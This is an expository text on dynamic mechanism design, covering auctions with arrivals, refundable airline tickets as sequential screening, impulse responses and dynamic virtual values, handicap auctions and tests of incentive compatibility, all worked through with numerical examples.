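Che and Choi (2026), in *Optimal Auction Design for Dynamic Stochastic Environments*, study arrivals by combining Myerson's auction with queueing theory. Buyers and identical goods turn up at random times, as on a cloud computing service, and each unit of time in the queue costs a buyer c. Each buyer has a single value, knows it on arrival and reports it once. If a report of s leads to a winning probability Q(s), an average payment X(s) and an average wait W(s), the constraints for a buyer with value t are

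U(t) = tQ(t) − X(t) − cW(t) ≥ 0

U(t) ≥ tQ(s) − X(s) − cW(s) for every s

Waiting costs all types the same, so cW works like a payment that never reaches the seller. The truth-telling constraint is otherwise the static one, and the envelope formula still holds. (A buyer could also lie and then leave the queue early. Che and Choi set this possibility aside and show afterwards that their solution leaves no incentive for it.)

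The new difficulty is deciding which buyers to let wait. With a regular distribution, the optimal policy gives each good to the waiting buyer with the highest value, and the value a buyer needs to stay in the queue rises with the queue's length. An extra buyer is most useful when the queue is short, because the next good might otherwise go unsold or go to a buyer who faces no competition. As arrivals become very frequent, the policy approaches an ordinary uniform-price auction of several units with Myerson's reserve price.

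The constraints change when bidders learn over time. *Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Pavan, Segal and Toikka, 2014) traces research on optimal mechanisms for this setting to Baron and Besanko (1984), who studied a regulator and a monopoly over two periods. They measured how informative the firm's first-period type was about its second-period type, an early version of what the field now calls the impulse response. Eső and Szentes (2007) extended the two-period analysis to auctions with several bidders.

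### Reporting at each date

In a dynamic direct mechanism, each bidder confidentially reports a new type at every date, and the mechanism sets allocations and payments based on the reports so far. Truth-telling requires that a bidder who has been honest so far, and expects the others to be honest, cannot gain from any plan to misreport, now or later. Pavan and colleagues assume that bidders' types are independent of one another, except through the effects of what each bidder has already received. This assumption rules out the side bets of Cremer and McLean.

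With one buyer and two dates, the constraints are short enough to write out. At signing, the buyer knows a first type t, which determines how likely each value is. Later the buyer learns the value v. The rules set p(t, v), the probability of getting the object, and x(t, v), the total payment. In this notation, the constraints in *Screening Frontiers* begin with honesty about the value:

v p(t, v) − x(t, v) ≥ v p(t, r) − x(t, r) for all t, v and r

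At signing, the buyer's expected payoff U(t) is the average of v p(t, v) − x(t, v) over the values that type t might turn out to have. Honesty about the first type requires

U(t) ≥ E[v p(s, v) − x(s, v) | t] for all t and s

The average on the right still uses type t's own probabilities, because lying changes the buyer's contract but not what the buyer will later learn. Participation requires U(t) ≥ 0 for every t.

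### A ticket with a refund

Suppose a seat costs an airline 1. One third of buyers are leisure travellers, whose values are uniform between 1 and 2. Two thirds are business travellers, whose values are uniform between 0 and 1 if their meeting is cancelled and between 2 and 3 if it goes ahead. The two outcomes are equally likely. At booking, travellers know only which group they belong to.

If the airline waits until travellers know their values, it faces values spread evenly from 0 to 3. Its best price is 2, which a third of travellers accept, so its profit is 1/3 per traveller. It could make 1/2 by selling everyone a non-refundable ticket at booking for 1.5, the average value in both groups. But whenever a meeting fell through, it would spend 1 on a seat that the traveller values at only 0.5 on average.

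The airline does better by offering two tickets at booking. One costs 1.5 and has no refund. The other costs 1.75 and has a refund of 1, so its holder flies if the value is above 1 and otherwise takes the money. To a business traveller, the second ticket is worth 0.5 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.75, exactly what it costs. The expected gains are:

| Traveller | 1.5, no refund | 1.75, refund of 1 |
|---|---|---|
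| Leisure | 0 | −0.25 |
| Business | 0 | 0 |

Nobody gains by taking the other group's ticket, and a slightly lower price for the refundable ticket would make business travellers strictly prefer it. The airline earns 0.5 from each leisure traveller. From each business traveller it earns 0.75, because it pays out 1 either way, as a refund or as the cost of the seat. The average is

⅓ × 0.5 + ⅔ × 0.75 = 2/3

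This is twice what the airline earns by waiting. It is also the whole surplus, since travellers fly exactly when their value exceeds the cost of the seat and their average gain is zero.

Courty and Li (2000) developed the theory of such refund contracts in *Sequential Screening*. In the 1998 draft, they explain that a traveller with a refund of k ends up with the flight or the money, whichever is worth more, so the ticket is worth the average of max(k, v). This average rises when the possible values are more spread out, which is why the refund appeals to business travellers. Some of them will regret their choice. For example, one who turns out to value the flight at 2.5 has paid 1.75 for a seat that was available for 1.5.

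### Lies in combination

The truth-telling constraint at signing covers only a buyer who lies about the first type and then reports the value honestly. A buyer can also lie twice, using the second lie to hide the first. Suppose the airline cuts the price of the non-refundable ticket to 1.4, so that a business traveller would gain 0.1 by claiming to be a leisure traveller. To prevent this, the airline fines anyone who buys that ticket and later reports a value outside the range from 1 to 2. Business travellers' values are always outside that range, so a business traveller who lied at signing and then reported honestly would always pay the fine. But the traveller can report a value of 1.5 instead, avoid the fine and keep the 0.1.

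The fine violates the constraint on reporting values, which must hold for every pair of first report and value, including pairs that honest buyers never produce. When it holds for every pair, a buyer who has lied about the first type still does best to report the value honestly, because only the value matters from then on. We then only need to check that buyers can't gain by lying once. Over longer horizons, Pavan and colleagues get the same simplification by assuming a Markov process, in which a bidder's future types depend on the current type but not on earlier ones.

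Myerson extended the revelation principle to several dates in 1986, so a seller who could use any sequence of offers, options and cancellations needs to consider only dynamic direct mechanisms. As with a single date, the mechanism carries out each bidder's original plan for them, but now one report at a time. In the ticket example, travellers report their group at booking and their value before departure. Leisure travellers always get a seat and pay 1.5. Business travellers pay 0.75 at booking and another 1 for a seat if their value is above 1.

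The principle guarantees honesty only from bidders who have been honest so far. After a lie, the mechanism has a false record, and the bidder's best response may be to lie again. The principle also lets the seller withhold information from bidders, and the mechanisms of Pavan and colleagues reveal to each bidder only their own allocation. A bidder who knew the rivals' earlier reports could tailor a lie to them, so honesty would have to be best for each set of reports the bidder might see, not only on average.

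### Why learning late helps the seller

Bidders can combine lies across dates, but they have fewer profitable lies than if they had known everything at signing. Pavan and colleagues point out that a bidder must report each piece of information before learning the next, so more allocation rules are compatible with honest reporting than in a static problem with the same information.

If business travellers already knew their values at booking, those with a value of 2.5 would buy the non-refundable ticket, because they would gain 1 from it and only 0.75 from the refundable one. Those with a value of 0.5 would buy neither. The airline's best option would then be to charge everyone 2, which would again earn it 1/3. In the example, however, business travellers have to choose a ticket before they know their values, and on average they gain nothing from either ticket.

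### Taking part only once

The participation constraint applies only at signing, when the buyer knows the first type but not the value. It therefore lies between the interim condition, in which bidders know their values, and the ex ante condition, in which they know nothing. A buyer may well later regret signing. A leisure traveller who pays 1.5 and turns out to have a value of 1.1 loses 0.4, and would cancel if the airline collected the money at departure.

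A bond solves this problem. The seller takes a deposit at signing, returns it to buyers who stay until the end, and keeps it if they leave. A buyer who stays pays the same total as before, so the deposit does not change anyone's expected payoff from reporting honestly. If the deposit exceeds the most a buyer could lose by staying, no buyer gains by leaving, and the seller can ignore the participation constraints at later dates. An advance payment has the same effect. Once the leisure traveller has paid the 1.5, flying is worth 1.1 and staying at home is worth nothing.

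The argument assumes that buyers have enough cash at signing, that they trust the seller to return the deposit, and that courts will let the seller keep the deposit if a buyer leaves. If any of these assumptions fails, the contract has to keep buyers willing to stay at every date, which is a harder problem. Bergemann and Välimäki also assume that the seller can commit at the start to a contract for the whole relationship.

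With full commitment and a suitable bond, buyers earn rent only from what they know at signing. They cannot profit from later information that they could predict no better than the seller, because the seller can charge for its expected benefit in advance. In the ticket example, travellers gain nothing even from their private information at signing, since both groups value the non-refundable ticket at 1.5 on average. If business travellers valued every flight 0.2 more, they would gain 0.2 from the non-refundable ticket, so the airline would have to price the refundable ticket to give them at least the same gain.

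### When to offer a refund

Refunds save the seller the cost of seats that travellers turn out not to want, and offering different refunds sorts the travellers into groups. These aims can conflict. Courty and Li's draft proves that, with two groups, the best refund for the group with higher or more uncertain values equals the cost of the seat, so its members fly exactly when they value the seat at more than it costs. The other group's refund may have to differ from that cost to make its ticket less attractive to the first group.

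Suppose a seat costs 1.2 instead of 1. Leisure travellers with values between 1 and 1.2 should now stay at home, and a refund of 1.2 would persuade them to. This would save the airline only 0.02 per leisure traveller. But a business traveller would gain 0.33 by buying the same ticket, so the airline would have to offer business travellers the same gain on their own ticket. The airline does better to keep selling the leisure ticket for 1.5 without a refund, even though some leisure travellers will fly when the seat costs more than it is worth to them. The refundable ticket then costs 1.85 with a refund of 1.2, and the airline earns 0.533 per buyer out of a possible 0.54. Courty and Li describe such low refunds as a subsidy to the travellers who face less uncertainty.

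*Screening Frontiers* gives conditions under which it is optimal to charge everyone the same price and offer no refunds, as many sellers do. Higher first types must be more likely to have high values, and their values must also be proportionally more spread out, meaning that the ratio between any two percentiles is at least as large for a higher type. The result assumes that serving a buyer costs the seller nothing. If there is a cost and every value exceeds it, the condition on percentile ratios must hold for values minus the cost.

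For example, suppose that serving a buyer costs nothing and that half of buyers (the low types) have values uniform between 1 and 2, and the other half (the high types) between 1 and 4. The 90th percentile is 1.7 times the 10th for low types and 2.8 times for high types, and the condition also holds for every other pair of percentiles. At a non-refundable price of 1.5, everyone buys and the seller earns 1.5 per buyer. High types gain 1 on average, and the seller might try to recover some of this by making the low types' ticket refundable, at a price of 1.625 with a refund of 1.5.

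Low types would still break even, but half of them would claim the refund, and revenue from each low type would fall from 1.5 to 0.875. High types would gain 0.917 from this ticket instead of 1, so the seller could raise the price of their non-refundable ticket by only 0.083. Average revenue would fall to 1.23. The refund destroys a lot of surplus among low types, whose values are often below 1.5, and high types find the ticket with the refund nearly as attractive as the original.

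The conclusion does not depend on how common each type is. If more than 60% of buyers were high types, the best price would rise to 2.5 and low types would stay away, but the seller would still offer no refund. The original ticket example does not satisfy the conditions, for two reasons. Business travellers whose meetings are cancelled value a seat at less than its cost of 1, so a refund can save that cost. Business travellers' values are also more spread out than leisure travellers' without being higher overall.

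### Evidence from airlines

*Screening with Refunds* uses an airline's records of individual bookings and finds that passengers cancelled 12.15% of tickets, and cancelled more often when the cancellation fee was lower. These fees brought in 2.69% of revenue. The theory predicts more cancellations at lower fees because uncertain travellers choose tickets with low fees, and because a low fee makes any traveller more willing to cancel. A simple comparison of cancellation rates cannot separate these two effects.

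Ghili, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Second-degree Price Discrimination*, ran a pricing experiment with an international airline in Asia. The airline sold seat selection to passengers who had already booked, and wanted to know whether to offer a discount to those who bought it at least three days before departure. Some passengers in the experiment got a discount only for buying early, while others got it whenever they bought. Among people who had booked between 3 and 14 days ahead, the following shares bought seat selection:

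| Discount | Bought early | Bought late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.04% | 4.57% | 5.61% |
| 30%, early only | 1.68% | 4.10% | 5.78% |
| 60%, early only | 1.93% | 4.42% | 6.36% |
| 30%, any time | 1.25% | 4.98% | 6.24% |
| 60%, any time | 1.47% | 6.58% | 8.05% |

The discounts available at any time attracted passengers who would not have paid the full price. These passengers bought early or late in about the same proportions as the others, so the airline can learn little from the time of purchase about how much someone would pay. In the estimated model, with the original price set to 100, the best prices are 152 for early buyers and 155 for late ones. A single price of 154 earns almost exactly as much, about 10% more than the original price. Ghili and colleagues advised the airline to raise the price by about half and offer no early discount, and it did.

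The evidence for the higher price is weaker than the evidence about demand at a discount. The experiment only lowered prices, so the advice to raise them relies on the model being right outside the range the airline tested. The estimated link between willingness to pay and preferred timing is close to zero, but its standard error is six times as large as the estimate, so a moderate link in either direction is possible.

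The experiment also does not test the theory of refund contracts. Ghili and colleagues explain that passengers who have already booked a flight have no reason to be unsure what choosing a seat is worth to them, so they model the choice between buying early and buying late as a matter of taste. An earlier abstract by Ghili, *An Empirical Analysis of Sequential Screening*, apparently describes the same experiment but assumes that passengers were still learning their values. It concludes that the airline should offer a 10% discount for buying early. The best price therefore depends on what buyers know when they choose, which purchase records do not show directly.

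## Deriving dynamic virtual values

A seller who signs up buyers early has to leave them rent only for what they know at signing. The amount of rent depends on how strongly that early knowledge affects their later values. Pavan and colleagues calculate this rent by following Myerson's steps for a single sale, and obtain a virtual value for each date.

Consider a seller who can, at no cost, supply one buyer with a good at each of several dates. The buyer's first value, t, is uniform between 0 and 1. Each later value is half the previous one plus a shock that is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The buyer knows t when signing the contract and learns each later value when its date comes. Later values can be negative, in which case the buyer would rather go without the good.

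### Rewriting later values as shocks

The second value, v, is only partly news to the buyer, because it depends on t. To isolate the new part, write

v = Z(t, ε)

where the shock ε has the same distribution whatever t is. Here Z(t, ε) = t/2 + ε. Any other process fits this form too, if we use the buyer's percentile as the shock. Let F₂(v | t) be the probability that a buyer who started at t has a second value of v or less, and let f₂(v | t) be its density. The percentile ε = F₂(v | t) is uniform between 0 and 1 for every t. Eső and Szentes (2007), in *Optimal Information Disclosure in Auctions and the Handicap Auction*, brought this technique to mechanism design.

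The impulse response I(t, v) is the change in the second value per unit of change in the first, with the shock held fixed. Differentiating F₂(Z(t, ε) | t) = ε with respect to t gives

I(t, v) = −(∂F₂(v | t)/∂t)/f₂(v | t)

If a buyer's first value is 0.6, the second value is uniform between −0.2 and 0.8, so its 70th percentile is 0.5. If the first value is 0.4, the 70th percentile is 0.4. Lowering the first value by 0.2 lowers the second value at the same percentile by 0.1, so the impulse response is ½.

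Pavan and colleagues prefer "impulse response", a term from time-series statistics, to Baron and Besanko's "informativeness", because the quantity does not measure how precisely the first value predicts the second. If the second value equals the first plus normally distributed noise, the impulse response is 1 however large the noise is, even though more noise makes the first value a worse predictor.

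### The payoff formula for two dates

Let p₁(t) be the probability that the buyer gets the first good and p₂(t, v) the probability of getting the second. There is only one buyer, so the subscripts stand for dates. Suppose a buyer of type t claims to be type s, then at the second date reports the value that type s would have had with the same shock. For example, a buyer of type 0.6 who claims to be type 0.4, and whose second value is 0.5, reports 0.4 at the second date.

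Both types face the same shocks, so the liar gets each good exactly as often as an honest type s, and pays the same on average. But the liar values the first good 0.2 more than type s does, and the second good 0.1 more. Since honesty must be at least as good as this lie,

U(t) ≥ U(s) + (t − s)p₁(s) + E[(Z(t, ε) − Z(s, ε)) p₂(s, Z(s, ε))]

This holds for t above s and for t below s. As t approaches s from either side, the inequality bounds the slope of U from below and from above, and the two bounds meet. So wherever U has a slope, which is almost everywhere,

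U′(t) = p₁(t) + E[I(t, v) p₂(t, v) | t]

In a single sale, the slope of the payoff is the winning probability. Here the slope also includes the probability of getting the second good, weighted by the impulse response.

The argument depends on describing lies in terms of shocks. If a plan instead fixes what to report for each actual value, a change in t changes how often the buyer makes each report, and the payoff can jump. Pavan and colleagues give an example in which the second value always equals the first. The seller offers the good for 0.5 to anyone who reports the same value twice, provided it is at least 0.5, and sells to nobody else. Honesty is optimal. A buyer who claims 0.8 and then reports the second value truthfully gets 0.3 if t is exactly 0.8 and nothing if t is 0.79 or 0.81, so the payoff from this plan has no derivative at 0.8. When lies are described in terms of shocks, the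 buyer has nothing to report at the second date, because the first value determines the second. A buyer who claims 0.8 then gets the good whatever their true type, and the payoff is t − 0.5, which has a slope of 1 everywhere.

### More dates and more bidders

With more dates, the same lie at signing affects the value of every later good. If δ is the discount factor and Iₖ is the impulse response of the value at date k to the first value, then

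U′(t) = E[p₁ + δI₂p₂ + δ²I₃p₃ + … | t]

When each value depends only on the one before, Iₖ is the product of the responses from each date to the next. In the example, I₃ is ½ × ½ = ¼. If the first value also affected the third directly, I₃ would be the sum of that direct effect and the effect through the second value. For example, adding a tenth of the first value to the third would raise I₃ to 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.35.

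The formula requires the impulse responses to stay within bounds, so that a small change in the first type has a small effect on the buyer's total payoff. If the horizon is infinite and each value is a constant times the previous one plus a shock, the constant times δ must be less than 1. With several bidders, types must be independent across bidders, and each pₖ also averages over the rivals' types.

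Revenue equivalence also holds in the dynamic setting, because the allocation rule fixes, up to a constant, what each initial type pays on average. Pavan and colleagues show the stronger result that, with one buyer, any two truthful mechanisms with the same allocation rule charge the same discounted total for almost every sequence of values, up to a constant.

### Substituting into revenue

Revenue is the surplus minus the buyer's payoff. Averaging the payoff over first types works as it did for one sale. With v₁ = t, expected revenue is therefore

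E[Σ δᵏ⁻¹ (vₖ − Iₖ × (1 − F(t))/f(t)) pₖ] − U(a)

where the sum runs over dates and a is the lowest first type. The expression multiplying pₖ is the dynamic virtual value:

current value − impulse response × (1 − F(t))/f(t)

At the first date, the impulse response is 1, which gives Myerson's virtual value. At later dates, F and f are still the distribution and density of the first type, because the buyer knew only that type when signing the contract.

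In the example, (1 − F(t))/f(t) = 1 − t, so the dynamic virtual values are 2t − 1 at the first date, v₂ − (1 − t)/2 at the second and v₃ − (1 − t)/4 at the third. The seller can supply a good at every date, and supplying one does not affect later values, so the best rule is to supply whenever the current virtual value is positive.

| Date | Buyer who started at 0.6 | Buyer who started at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
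| 1 | Gets the good | Does not get the good |
| 2 | Gets it if the value exceeds 0.2 | Gets it if the value exceeds 0.3 |
| 3 | Gets it if the value exceeds 0.1 | Gets it if the value exceeds 0.15 |

Supplying the good whenever its value is positive would be efficient. Under that rule, a buyer who started at 0.6 would get the good at the second date 80% of the time instead of 60%, and a buyer who started at 0.4 would get it 70% of the time instead of 40%.

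The thresholds depend on the first value even when it no longer helps predict later values. Suppose both buyers have a value of 0.5 at the second date. They have identical prospects from then on, but at the third date one needs a value above 0.1 and the other a value above 0.15. The seller sets the higher threshold to discourage buyers from claiming a low value at signing.

### Selling the later goods as options

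The seller can carry out this rule without asking for any reports. Bergemann and Välimäki describe it as a menu of options, in which the buyer pays an up-front fee for the right to purchase later at a fixed price. For the second good in the example, the fee for a price of q is (0.5 − q)². A buyer who starts at 0.6 pays 0.09 for the right to buy at 0.2. This right is worth 0.18 to the buyer on average, which leaves an average gain of 0.09 after the fee. If the same buyer paid 0.04 for the right to buy at 0.3, the average gain would be only 0.085. No buyer gains by taking an option meant for another type.

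| Way of selling the second good | Seller's revenue | Buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Wait until the buyer knows v, then charge 0.375 | 0.141 | 0.081 |
| At signing, charge everyone 0.125 for the right to a free good | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| At signing, offer the menu of options | 0.167 | 0.083 |

The price of 0.375 comes from applying Myerson's static formula to the distribution of second values, which is correct for a seller who waits. Both the seller and the buyer do better on average with the menu. Providing the good for free is the most efficient arrangement, but every buyer must be willing to sign, so the fee can't exceed what the right to the good is worth to a buyer whose initial value is 0.

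If supplying a good at one date affects what the seller can do later, the seller can't treat each date separately. Suppose the seller has only one good and can supply it at either the first date or the second. For a buyer whose initial value is 0.55, selling immediately yields a virtual value of 0.1, while waiting and selling only if the virtual value is positive at the second date yields 0.151 on average. The seller should wait because the rent term halves at the second date, even though selling immediately would create 0.55 of value and no plan for the second date would create more than 0.30 on average.

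### Why later information earns no rent

A buyer who starts at 0.6 and then has a second value of 0.5 pays the fee of 0.09 and the price of 0.2, and gains 0.21. If the second value is below 0.2, the buyer loses the fee. These gains and losses average 0.09, which is the rent for knowing t.

Suppose the seller could observe the shock but not the first value, t. The seller would ask the buyer to report only t and, as before, would supply the second good when the shock exceeds 0.5 − t. The buyer's payoff would still rise with t at a rate equal to half the probability of getting the good. A buyer with t = 0.6 would therefore still keep 0.09, and the seller's revenue would still be 0.167.

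Eső and Szentes (2017), in *Dynamic contracting*, prove this irrelevance result in general. If a seller can implement an allocation rule when the shocks are private, the buyer's rent and the seller's highest revenue from that rule are the same as if the seller could observe the shocks and contract on them. The result assumes that payoffs are linear in money, that the seller can commit, and that payoffs and later types respond smoothly to earlier types. It does not require higher types to get more of the good, and it also covers buyers or employees who take hidden actions.

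The seller in this comparison observes the shock, not the value. A seller who saw the value would also learn something about t, and could use it for side bets like those of Cremer and McLean.

The result also applies only when the allocation rule is fixed. Eső and Szentes stress that the two problems are not equivalent, because a seller who observes the shocks can implement more rules. If buyers would lie about private shocks under the best of these rules, observing the shocks does raise revenue.

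The result can also fail when first types are discrete. Suppose the only possible first values are 0.4 and 0.6, and the seller wants the buyer who starts at 0.4 to get the second good when its value exceeds 0.3. With observable shocks, a buyer who starts at 0.6 and claims 0.4 gets the good 40% of the time and values it 0.1 more, so the seller must leave this buyer a payoff 0.04 higher than the low type's. With private shocks, the liar can also buy in some cases where the low type would not, and so buys half the time and gains 0.045 more than the low type. The buyer gains the extra 0.005 by adjusting the second report after the first lie. This extra gain shrinks with the square of the gap between types, so with a continuum of types the extra gains sum to zero.

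If the second value does not depend on the first, the impulse response is zero. The seller then supplies the second good efficiently and collects the whole surplus in advance, as Baron and Besanko found for two periods.

### How distortions change over time

In the example, distortions halve at each date. Besanko studied this kind of process in 1985 with an infinite horizon and a choice of quantity. Pavan and colleagues report that the quantity in his model depends only on the first and current types, and that the distortion shrinks over time but almost never reaches zero at a finite date.

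Battaglini found a different pattern in 2005 for a buyer whose value is always either low or high. Pavan, Segal and Toikka (2014), in *Supplement to "Dynamic Mechanism Design"*, explain it with shocks. Suppose a high value follows a high one with probability 0.8 and a low one with probability 0.4. We can then sort the shocks into three groups:

- the top 40% lead to a high value whatever the previous value was;
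- the middle 40% leave the value as it was;
- the bottom 20% lead to a low value whatever the previous value was.

A buyer who switches from low to high must have had a shock in the top group, which makes the value high whether it was low or high before. The first type therefore stops affecting later values, the impulse response drops to zero, and the seller supplies the efficient quantity from then on, even if the value later falls. A buyer who starts high gets the efficient quantity from the beginning.

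A buyer whose value stays low had a shock in the middle or bottom group, which together make up 60% of shocks. In two-thirds of these cases, a previously high value would have stayed high, so the impulse response is ⅔ and shrinks by a third with each further low value. Suppose the values are 3 and 4, equally likely at first, and supplying a quantity x costs x²/2, so the efficient quantity equals the value. While the value stays low, the seller supplies 2, then 2.33, then 2.56, approaching the efficient 3. With more than two possible values, only a switch to the highest one guarantees efficiency from then on, and such switches become rare as the number of values grows.

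Distortions do not fade if shocks are permanent. If each value equals the previous one plus a shock, the impulse response is always 1, and a buyer who starts at 0.6 needs a value above 0.4 at every date. The distortion stays the same even though the correlation between first and later values declines, contrary to economists' earlier conjecture that the two decline together.

Distortions can also grow. If the process has a steep stretch, where a difference of 0.1 between two values becomes 0.15 at the next date, then passing through that stretch raises the impulse response by half. Bergemann and Välimäki also describe models in which the buyer's private information concerns the process itself. Suppose a buyer's value starts at 1 and grows at an average rate of g a year, with random ups and downs. Only the buyer knows g, which is uniform between 0 and 0.1. After k years, a slightly higher g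 would have raised the value v in proportion to k, so the impulse response is kv and the virtual value is

v × (1 − k(0.1 − g))

This turns negative after 20 years for a buyer with g = 0.05 and after 50 years for one with g = 0.08, regardless of how the value has moved. The seller therefore offers leases of fixed length.

In all these cases the seller supplies too little. It supplies too much when the impulse response is negative, as Courty and Li found for travellers who differ in how uncertain they are about their values. Suppose a traveller's value for a flight is uniform between 1 − t and 1 + t, where t is uniform between 0.5 and 1, and a seat costs 0.5. After a bad shock, a traveller with a higher t would have an even lower value, so the impulse response, (v − 1)/t, is negative for values below 1. For t = 0.8, the virtual value is v − 0.25(v − 1), which exceeds 0.5 whenever v is above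 one third. The seller therefore flies travellers with values between one third and 0.5, who value the seat at less than it costs, for the same reason that the airline gave leisure travellers no refund.

The distortion can also depend on the current value. In one example from Pavan and colleagues, the second value lies between 0 and 1, and a higher first type makes high second values more likely. The impulse response is zero at both ends of the range, so the seller distorts the quantity only for values in between.

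### The handicap auction

Eső and Szentes (2007) apply the same method to a seller with one object and several bidders who have only a rough idea of its worth. The seller of an oil field, for example, can let bidders run tests whose results the seller doesn't see. The object should go to the bidder with the highest dynamic virtual value, if that value is positive. For two bidders like the buyer in the earlier example, who compete for a single good at the second date, each bidder's dynamic virtual value is v − (1 − t)/2.

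In the handicap auction, each bidder first chooses a premium from a menu, paying a higher fee for a smaller premium. The bidders then learn their values and enter a second-price auction, in which the winner pays their own premium plus the second-highest bid, or plus zero if that bid is negative. Each bidder therefore does best to bid their value minus their premium. The fees are set so that type t chooses a premium of (1 − t)/2, which makes this bid equal to the virtual value. With one bidder, the premium is the exercise price in an option contract.

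| Premium | Chosen by type | Fee with one bidder | Fee with two bidders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.160 | 0.114 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.090 | 0.060 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.040 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one bidder starts at 0.6 and ends up with a value of 0.5, while the other starts at 0.4 and ends up with 0.55. They bid 0.3 and 0.25, so the first bidder wins and pays 0.25 + 0.2 = 0.45, although the second values the object more. The auction earns 0.283 on average, compared with 0.247 for a second-price auction with the best reserve, held once the bidders know their values.

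Eső and Szentes also show that, under their conditions, the seller should let bidders learn everything they can. The information makes the object more likely to go to someone who values it highly, and the seller charges for that benefit in the first round. Ganuza had reached the opposite conclusion for a seller who must release the information before an ordinary second-price auction, where better-informed bidders keep more rent. Li and Shi later qualified Eső and Szentes's result by showing that a seller who can tailor the information to a bidder's first report can sometimes earn more by revealing only part of it.

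### Goods that bidders learn about by using

Advertisers often find out what an advertising slot is worth only by using it. Pavan and colleagues study a seller who allocates one good in each period to bidders who learn this way. A bidder's value changes only after the bidder wins, and the change does not depend on the current value. The impulse response is therefore always 1, so the seller subtracts the same rent term, (1 − F(t))/f(t), from a bidder's value in every period, and the bidder's first bid sets that term.

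Letting a bidder try the good reveals whether that bidder should have it again, so the seller should not simply pick the highest virtual value in each period. The seller instead gives each bidder an index, the highest average virtual value per period that the seller can get by serving that bidder for a while and stopping at the best moment. This average discounts both the virtual values and the periods. The good goes to the bidder with the highest index, if it is positive.

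Suppose bidder A's value is 0.75 and will not change. Bidder B's value is 0.6 and, after one use, will become either 0.9 or 0.3 with equal probability. Both initial values were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.8. Without handicaps, A's index is 0.75. The best trial for B is to use the good once and continue only if the value rises to 0.9. The first use is worth 0.6, and the half chance of continuing adds ½ × 0.9 × 4 = 1.8, for a total of 2.4 over an average of three discounted periods. B's index is therefore 2.4 / 3 = 0.8, so trying B first would be efficient.

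The handicaps of 0.25 for A and 0.4 for B reduce their indices to 0.5 and 0.4. The seller therefore gives the good to A in every period, so nobody finds out whether B would have valued it at 0.9.

After the first bids, the seller can run an efficient mechanism in which each bidder's handicap counts as an extra cost of serving that bidder. Bidders who were alike at the start can then face different terms. Separate second-price auctions with a reserve cannot reproduce this, because each auction ignores the earlier bids. Pavan and colleagues see this as a possible advantage of long-term contracts in procurement and search advertising. But a higher bid today can reduce a bidder's chance of winning later, because the bidder may try the good sooner and be disappointed. Myerson's test for truthfulness, that a higher report never reduces the chance of winning, is therefore not enough to determine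 whether bidders will be honest.

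## Verifying a dynamic mechanism and repairing it

A seller who supplies a good whenever its dynamic virtual value is positive has used only the local constraints at signing, which rule out small lies about the buyer's first type. The seller still has to check the resulting mechanism against every other lie. Myerson's monotonicity test no longer determines whether the mechanism is incentive compatible, because a report made today can raise the buyer's chance of getting the good at one date and lower it at another. The seller needs a test that weighs these changes against each other.

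### The exact test

With two dates, the slope of an honest buyer's payoff is p₁(t) + E[I(t, v) p₂(t, v) | t], where t is the first type, v the second value and I the impulse response. Let D(s, r) be the same slope for a buyer whose true first type is r but who reported s:

D(s, r) = p₁(s) + E[I(r, v) p₂(s, v) | r]

Truthful reporting of the first type is possible exactly when

∫ₛᵗ [D(r, r) − D(s, r)] dr ≥ 0 for all s and t

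This condition is called integral monotonicity. Pavan and colleagues proved it for any number of dates, with the same comparison repeated at each date. At the last date, it reduces to Myerson's rule that p₂(t, v) must not fall as v rises.

To prove it for two dates, let g(t) be the amount that type t loses by reporting s. Type s loses nothing by reporting s, so g(s) = 0. The honest payoff has slope D(t, t). A liar still does best to report the second value honestly, so the payoff formula also applies to the liar and gives a slope of D(s, t). The slope of g is therefore D(t, t) − D(s, t), and g(t) is the integral above. The lie is not profitable exactly when this integral is at least zero. Conversely, if the condition holds, the seller can set payments by the payoff formula so that no single lie is profitable, and then no combination of lies is profitable either.

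For example, take the buyer whose second value is half the first plus a shock, and consider only the second good. A buyer who starts at r gets it with probability r after an honest report and (r + 0.4)/2 after claiming 0.4. The impulse response is ½, so type 0.6 loses

∫ ½ [r − (r + 0.4)/2] dr = 0.005

by claiming 0.4, with the integral running from 0.4 to 0.6. This matches the menu of options, where the buyer gained 0.09 from the right option and 0.085 from the one meant for type 0.4.

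The proof depends on the Markov assumption, which makes honesty the best continuation even after a lie. Pavan and colleagues give a counterexample in which the good is worth the product of two types. Suppose each type is 0.5 or 0.8, and the seller supplies the good, for 0.5, only to buyers who report 0.8 twice. Honesty is optimal for buyers who have been honest so far, because the good is worth 0.64 to those with two high types and at most 0.4 to the rest. But if a buyer starts at 0.5, claims 0.8 and then draws 0.8, an honest second report would mean paying 0.5 for a good worth 0.4, so the buyer does better to lie again. A seller who assumed honesty after the first lie would underestimate the buyer's payoff from that lie. Townsend proposed a remedy in 1988, which is to ask buyers for their whole history of types at every date so that they can correct earlier lies.

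### Easier tests

Integral monotonicity is hard to check directly, so Pavan and colleagues offer four simpler tests. Three of them use a weighted total of the quantities a buyer receives, in which each date's quantity is multiplied by the discount factor and the impulse response to the type being reported. From strictest to weakest, the tests are:

| Test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Strong monotonicity | A higher report never lowers the quantity at any date |
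| Ex post monotonicity | A higher report never lowers the weighted total, whatever the later values |
| Average monotonicity | A higher report never lowers the average weighted total over later values |
| Single crossing | Reports below the true type give an average weighted total no higher than honesty does, and reports above it give one no lower |

An allocation that passes one test also passes every test below it and satisfies integral monotonicity. The first two tests also require that the allocation not affect how types evolve, and strong monotonicity requires that a higher type at one date make high types more likely later. If these conditions hold, the seller can supply each date separately, and the rent term and impulse responses never rise with the buyer's types, then every virtual value rises with those types, so the seller's allocation satisfies strong monotonicity.

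The example of travellers whose values are uniform between 1 − t and 1 + t shows why the weaker tests are useful. With a seat cost of 0.5, the candidate rule gives a seat to a traveller who reports t = 0.8 if their value is above 0.33, and to one who reports 0.9 if it is above 0.44. A traveller with a value of 0.4 therefore loses the seat by reporting the higher type, so the rule fails the strong test. But the impulse response is negative for values below 1. For a traveller of true type 0.8 with a value of 0.4, it is −0.75, so losing the seat raises the weighted total from −0.75 to 0. At values above 1, every traveller flies whatever type they reported. The rule therefore passes the ex post test, and the seller can use it.

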